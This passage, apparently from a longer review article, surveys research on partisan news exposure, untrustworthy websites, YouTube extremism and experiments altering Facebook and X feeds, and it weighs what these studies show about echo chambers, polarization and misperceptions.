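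Yang and González-Bailón did not measure partisanship, so it remains unclear whether people's online reading balances or reinforces what they watch on television. Their data end in August 2019, before the pandemic and the 2020 election.

### Untrustworthy sites and extremist videos

In *Selective Exposure to Misinformation* (2018), Guess, Nyhan and Reifler estimated that about one in four Americans visited a fake news website in the weeks around the 2016 election. The 10% of people with the most conservative online information diets made almost 60% of the visits.

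The published version, *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election* (2020), put the share of Americans who visited an untrustworthy website at 44.3%. This figure is probably higher because the published study used a broader category, "untrustworthy" sites, and a list of 490 of them. Both figures describe the same election, so a change in people's behaviour can't explain the difference. Even so, such sites supplied only about 6% of the news Americans consumed, according to Ellwood's *Study sheds light on exposure to fake news* (2020).

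Moore, Dahlke and Hancock (2023), in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election*, repeated the 2016 measurement for 2020 and found that 26.2% of Americans had visited an untrustworthy site. They used a list of 1,796 sites and included browsing on phones. Both should have raised the figure, so the decline since 2016 looks real, but it was mostly among people with liberal media diets. Among the tenth with the most conservative diets, 85% had visited an untrustworthy site in 2016, and that share did not fall significantly. In both years, people who knew more about politics were more likely to visit these sites, so political ignorance is a poor explanation for the visits.

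In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) found even greater concentration on YouTube. From July to December 2020, they gave 1,181 people a browser extension that recorded which videos they watched and which recommendations YouTube showed beside them. They used lists from other researchers and monitoring groups to identify "extremist" channels, such as the white supremacist David Duke's, and milder "alternative" ones, of which Joe Rogan's was the most prominent.

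About 15% of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel, and 6% watched at least one from an extremist channel. Just 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist ones. Most of the viewing was by people who already subscribed to a channel of the same type. People who had scored high on hostility toward women in a 2018 survey watched far more.

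Chen and colleagues also tested the idea that YouTube's recommendations lead people down a "rabbit hole". They looked for cases in which someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to any channel of that type. Such cases involved 3% of participants and 0.01% of video visits. However, YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019, and the study's data, which start in 2020, can't show whether some subscribers first found their channels through the old system.

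### What the records miss

Muise and colleagues recorded web use only on desktop and laptop computers, as did Yang and González-Bailón. Muise's team argues that people's news habits on phones are similar. Yang and González-Bailón accept that desktop records underestimate exposure to news.

A list of visited pages doesn't include headlines that someone reads in a Facebook feed without clicking. Political content also appears in places that researchers don't classify as news. In *Non-News Websites Expose People to More Political Content Than News Websites*, Wojcieszak, Menchen-Trevino and colleagues report this result for three countries. Someone who visits politically moderate news sites could therefore still see one-sided political content overall.

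Scores for whole sites can also hide choices within a site. A liberal who reads only the liberal columnists in a mixed newspaper gets a centrist score. Peterson and colleagues found some sign of this selection, with an isolation index of 33 points for neutral election articles and 42 for strongly slanted ones. Facebook's own records later showed more separation by article than by site. Missing these choices mostly makes news diets look more mixed than they are, while scoring a mainstream newspaper by its readers' politics makes them look less mixed.

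### From exposure to belief

Even a very one-sided news diet may not change anyone's mind. In Peterson and colleagues' panel, people with partisan news diets already disagreed sharply about Clinton and Trump in August 2016, and their views were no further apart by the end of the election. They may have had little room to move further apart, since only 10% of partisans rated the other party's candidate above 25 out of 100 at the start.

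Wojcieszak, de Leeuw and colleagues (2023), in *No Polarization from Partisan News*, covered a longer period, combining a year of browsing records with two surveys of the same people, in one group of 303 and another of 904. They found no association between exposure to partisan news and changes in people's positions on issues or in affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other. The study had no phone data and missed partisan pages that people followed on social media, a limitation noted in PsyPost's *Exposure to partisan news is not associated with polarization, study finds*. The researchers could also have missed a small effect with groups of this size, and neither this study nor Peterson's covers the years in which people formed their loyalties.

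Media use could also leave people with false beliefs without changing how they feel about the parties. In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Li, Bond and colleagues (2026) tested whether social media use leads to false beliefs, tracking the apps and websites people used on phones, tablets and computers. They surveyed one panel five times around the 2020 election and another seven times during the Covid-19 pandemic, and had usable tracking for 624 people in the first panel and 1,010 in the second.

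Before each survey, the researchers picked true and false claims from stories that were getting heavy engagement on social media. They then scored how well each participant told the two apart, with 0.5 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect. The average was about 0.75. Tracked time on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram had no significant relation to the scores, even among people who called that platform their most important source of news. If social media misled people in general, scores should have been lower after periods of heavier use.

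People who reported using YouTube more scored very slightly better, as did people in the pandemic panel who reported using Twitter more. Li and colleagues suspect that this comes from people misreporting their habits. Because of such errors, Guess and his co-authors gave more weight to measured behaviour in 2018.

However, Li and colleagues measured time, not content, so an hour of family photographs counts the same as an hour of political videos. A small group that uses social media mainly for false stories could become worse at telling true from false without noticeably changing the average.

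## Facebook's records and experiments with social media feeds

The 2018 paper had less evidence on social media than on its other topics. Guess and Nyhan later joined the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, in which academics worked with researchers at Meta, Facebook's parent company, to analyse the company's records and alter the feeds of users who had agreed to take part.

There is little evidence that the 2018 paper led to this project. The project's 2023 study of like-minded sources, by Nyhan and colleagues, cites Guess's tracking study but not the 2018 paper. The 2018 paper's clearest influence is on literature reviews. The Social Science Research Council took from it the contrast between the findings of laboratory studies and those of behavioural records. *Echo Chambers, Filter Bubbles, and Polarisation*, a review for the Royal Society by Ross Arguedas, Robertson and colleagues,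 cites it on causes of polarization other than the media, such as political parties and like-minded social circles. The review also concludes that echo chambers are less common than people assume, but it describes a survey of seven countries in which the United States was the only one where more than 10% of people relied entirely on partisan sources for online news.

### What users saw on Facebook

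Facebook estimates each user's politics from their behaviour, on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right). Nyhan and colleagues gave each page or group the average score of its audience. They counted friends, pages and groups at 0.4 or below as liberal, those at 0.6 or above as conservative, and the rest as neither. They measured what American adults saw in their feeds from late June to late September 2020.

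| | All posts | Political posts | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share from like-minded sources | 50.4% | 55% | 47% |
| Users with over 75% from like-minded sources | 20.6% | 29% | 20.6% |
| Users with at least 25% from cross-cutting sources | 32.2% | 31.7% | 26.9% |
| Median share of the whole feed | 100% | 6.9% | 6.7% |

The median user got only 14.7% of posts from cross-cutting sources. If an echo chamber means getting more than three quarters of one's posts from like-minded sources, the 2018 paper's claim of "at most a minority" holds, though that minority is about 48 million of Facebook's 231 million monthly users in the country. If the threshold is one half, which Muise and colleagues used for television, 51% of users are in an echo chamber.

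These figures describe the sources of posts, not their content. Nyhan explained the difference in Reimagining the Internet's *Facebook scores your politics with a number*. A hunting page with a conservative audience counts as like-minded for a conservative even if it never mentions a law, and a fast-food chain's page probably counts as neither like-minded nor opposing. A cousin's holiday photographs count as like-minded if the cousin votes the same way. The figures also leave out everything people saw elsewhere.

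Facebook's records do weaken the 2018 paper's account of mixed news diets. Most feeds were mixed mainly because they included many sources with no clear political leaning, and relatively few users saw much from the other side. Flaxman and colleagues had found something similar in browsing records, where people's news diets were moderate because they read moderate outlets.

### Separation by site and by article

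González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, studied only political news. Using combined data on 208 million users, they compared the news that people could have seen from their friends, pages and groups with what appeared in their feeds and what they engaged with. Conservatives and liberals saw very different news. A substantial part of the news on Facebook had an exclusively conservative audience, with no liberal equivalent, and that part contained most of the stories that Meta's fact-checkers had labelled false.

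In Northeastern Global News' *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says*, Lazer put the conservative share of the labelled stories at 97%. He added that pages and groups separated the two sides much more than friends did. People keep friends they disagree with but have little reason to follow a page they dislike.

In an interview with Grossmann (2023), *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, Guess, a co-author of the 2018 paper, said that separation on Facebook looked much more pronounced than earlier evidence had suggested, including some of his own. But he saw no reason to revise his view that false news had not swung many votes in 2016, because the people who read most of it already had strongly conservative news diets.

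It is less clear whether Facebook's ranking causes the separation. González-Bailón and colleagues reported more separation in the news people saw than in the news they could have seen. Solomon Messing, who had worked on Facebook's 2015 study, objected in *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (Messing, 2023) that this was true only when they scored whole sites, and that ranking made no meaningful difference overall when they scored individual articles. Site scores are misleading for a site like YouTube, which hosts videos from both extremes but gets a score near the middle.

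González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the average combines opposite effects. Ranking increased separation for articles shared by friends and pages, and reduced it for articles shared in groups. Both sides agree that Facebook's algorithms for suggesting friends, pages and groups, which the study didn't test, could also divide people. Messing seems right about the overall effect of ranking, which supports the doubts about filter bubbles raised in the 2018 paper. However, the article scores he prefers also show more separation in total.

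Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, measured the slant of individual articles. They trained a language model on experts' ratings to score about a million articles from 2019. On Facebook, the average gap in slant between the articles Republicans and Democrats clicked was 89% of the gap between the average Fox News article and the average New York Times article. It was 53% larger than it would have been if every article had its outlet's average slant.

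The two parties' reading still overlaps. The average gap between them is 0.82 standard deviations, and a standard deviation measures how widely articles vary in slant. If each party's articles followed a bell curve with that spread, the curves would share about two thirds of their area.

Braghieri and colleagues found that Republicans and Democrats who went directly to an outlet's homepage read articles of nearly the same slant within that outlet. The older browsing studies scored whole outlets. That method therefore works fairly well for direct visits, which made up most of the news reading that Flaxman and colleagues recorded, but it misses part of the separation on social media.

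### Changing people's feeds

To test whether one-sided feeds affect people's views, Nyhan and colleagues ran an experiment with 23,377 users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Facebook moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feeds of a randomly chosen half. These posts fell from 53.7% of what users saw to 36.2%, or from about 143 a day to 92. Cross-cutting posts rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and posts from sources that were neither like-minded nor cross-cutting rose from 25.6% to 35.9%.

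Users who saw fewer like-minded posts engaged with a larger share of them, which offset part of the change. Surveys after the election found no measurable effect on any of eight outcomes, including affective polarization, extremity of political views and belief in false claims.

The experiment was large enough for Nyhan and colleagues to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction. On a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. Seven of the eight estimates were no larger than 0.03, which would move that person to the 51st percentile. The largest estimate, for votes and views of the candidates, was 0.056, in the direction of slightly more party loyalty among people who saw fewer like-minded posts.

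Nyhan, Settle and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2023) only removed a wrongly described variable from a supplementary table and did not affect these results.

Guess was a lead author on two other experiments, which he described to Grossmann. One showed Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first instead of a ranked feed. They spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, and the share of posts from untrustworthy sources almost doubled from under 3%. The other removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. People saw less untrustworthy content, but they also knew less about recent news, because reshares had brought them much of their reliable news too. Neither experiment detectably changed political attitudes.

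Nyhan takes these results as evidence that social media affects political views less than people think. In the second part of his interview with Reimagining the Internet, he argued that people mistake social media for the cause of polarization because it makes polarization visible. He attributes American polarization mainly to how the parties re-sorted after the civil rights era. He wants researchers to focus on the small minority who see a great deal of harmful material, and on specific dangers such as attempts to overturn elections. He made a similar argument in 2016 about the outsized influence of the few people in echo chambers.

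### Objections to the 2020 experiments

Meta supplied the data, and its employees were among the authors. The academics controlled the analysis and the text, took no money from Meta, and registered their plans before they had the data. Meta could not block publication. These rules protect strongly against suppressed or distorted results, but Meta still decided how its platform worked while the experiments ran.

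In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues criticised the newest-first experiment because Facebook had temporarily changed its ranking after the 2020 election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. People who kept the ranked feed therefore saw less misinformation than usual. Readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal ranking protects users from misinformation better than a newest-first feed does.

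The criticism is a good reason not to generalise from that comparison, but it doesn't affect Nyhan and colleagues' exposure figures, which end in September. Their experiment, however, ran through the emergency period, so it partly tested the effect of seeing fewer like-minded posts when the feed was unusually clean.

Three months is also short compared with the decade or more that many people had already spent on Facebook, as Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge. They found no sign that the effect varied with age or years since joining, which is mildly reassuring, but almost everyone in the experiment already had settled habits and political views.

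They also acknowledge that reducing like-minded posts may not have the opposite effect to increasing them. People whose views have already hardened may not soften when they see fewer such posts, even if seeing more would have hardened their views further. The team chose to reduce exposure for ethical reasons, so the experiment can't show what increasing it would do.

Experiments that change a few people's feeds also do not measure how ranking influences what everyone else posts. If angry posts get the most attention, politicians, publishers and ordinary users have a reason to write more of them. Altering about 12,000 feeds on a platform with 231 million users does not remove that incentive, and both groups in the experiment see the resulting posts. Guess similarly conceded to Grossmann that the experiments did not test how platforms affect political leaders and journalists.

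### Hostile posts on X

Researchers have since run experiments on X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) gave 1,256 participants a browser extension during the 2024 presidential campaign. The extension reordered their feeds to change how much hostile political content they saw. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility toward the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post with at least four.

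An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. In one experiment, the extension pushed these posts far down the feed for a week, which cut exposure by 91%. Participants then rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than a control group did. In a separate experiment, the extension added about 11 flagged posts a day that matched the participant's own politics, and ratings fell by 2.5 degrees.

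These results can be reconciled with those of the Facebook experiment. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded posts of every kind, so the share of uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% to 2.81%, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all the hostile posts from feeds that contained many of them. The effects are also small. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of about 20 degrees, a change of 2.1 degrees is about 0.1 standard deviations, which is roughly the largest effect consistent with the Facebook results.

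The X experiment therefore supports Guess and colleagues' concession that partisan content can spread hostility without an echo chamber, and it doesn't contradict their 2018 claim about exposure. It is also relevant to the worry about reducing versus increasing exposure, since the two had effects of about equal size. But Piccardi and colleagues measured attitudes right after a single week, and the changes in anger and sadness they saw while people were using the feed did not appear in the final survey.

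Platforms may have little commercial reason to make such a change. The 2024 version reported no significant effect on engagement, but according to The Decoder, the published study found that people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either its ranked "For you" feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Some participants had already been using the ranked feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off.

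Turning the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right. Users were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. On a combined index of political opinions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect, although that comparison included about three times as many people. Neither change affected party loyalty or affective polarization.

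Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain the difference. The ranked feed showed more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organisations. Some people who switched to it began following conservative activists, and would still see those activists' posts if they switched back. If something similar happened on Facebook, an experiment that turned off its ranking in 2020 would have come too late to show the effect.

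This explanation is plausible, but the people who had chosen a chronological feed before the study may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Facebook's ranking in 2020 also reduced how much politics people saw, while X's increased it.

The experiment is mainly about persuasion, but its records of feeds also bear on exposure. Conservative posts made up only 5.4% of the political content in Democrats' chronological feeds on X and 9.3% in their ranked feeds. Both feeds were very one-sided, but the algorithm that moved opinion to the right also made Democrats' feeds slightly less one-sided, which is the opposite of a filter bubble.

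TikTok's recommendations also differ by party. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, ran 323 tests with automated accounts. Those trained on Republican videos got about 11.5% more content from their own side than the Democratic accounts did, as PsyPost reports, while the Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more from the other side. Tests with automated accounts can reveal a bias in recommendations, but not how many real users have one-sided feeds.

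### Contact with opponents

In *Are Filter Bubbles Real?* (2019), the media scholar Axel Bruns argues that isolation is the wrong thing to worry about, and that committed partisans do meet opposing views and often fight them. On this account, the 2018 paper is right that most people are not cut off from the other side, but this is not reassuring, because contact can be hostile.

A study of X published in August 2026 describes how ranking could encourage such contact. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), X's algorithm puts engagement above everything else and shows more infuriating posts to people who call themselves Democrats. The A.V. Club's *X's algorithm effectively ragebaits Democrats* adds that replies heavily influence what a user sees next, so someone who argues with a post she hates may see more like it. The finding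 doesn't show how much of this is contact with opponents, because some infuriating posts probably come from a user's own side, complaining about the other.

Bruns's argument fits X better than Facebook, where the median user saw few cross-cutting posts in 2020. Contact with the other side also doesn't always worsen people's feelings toward it. Participants in Nyhan and colleagues' experiment saw more content from the other side, and their feelings toward it did not measurably change. Piccardi and colleagues cite two other field experiments that altered people's feeds, for example by adding content from the other party, of which one reduced polarization and the other increased it.
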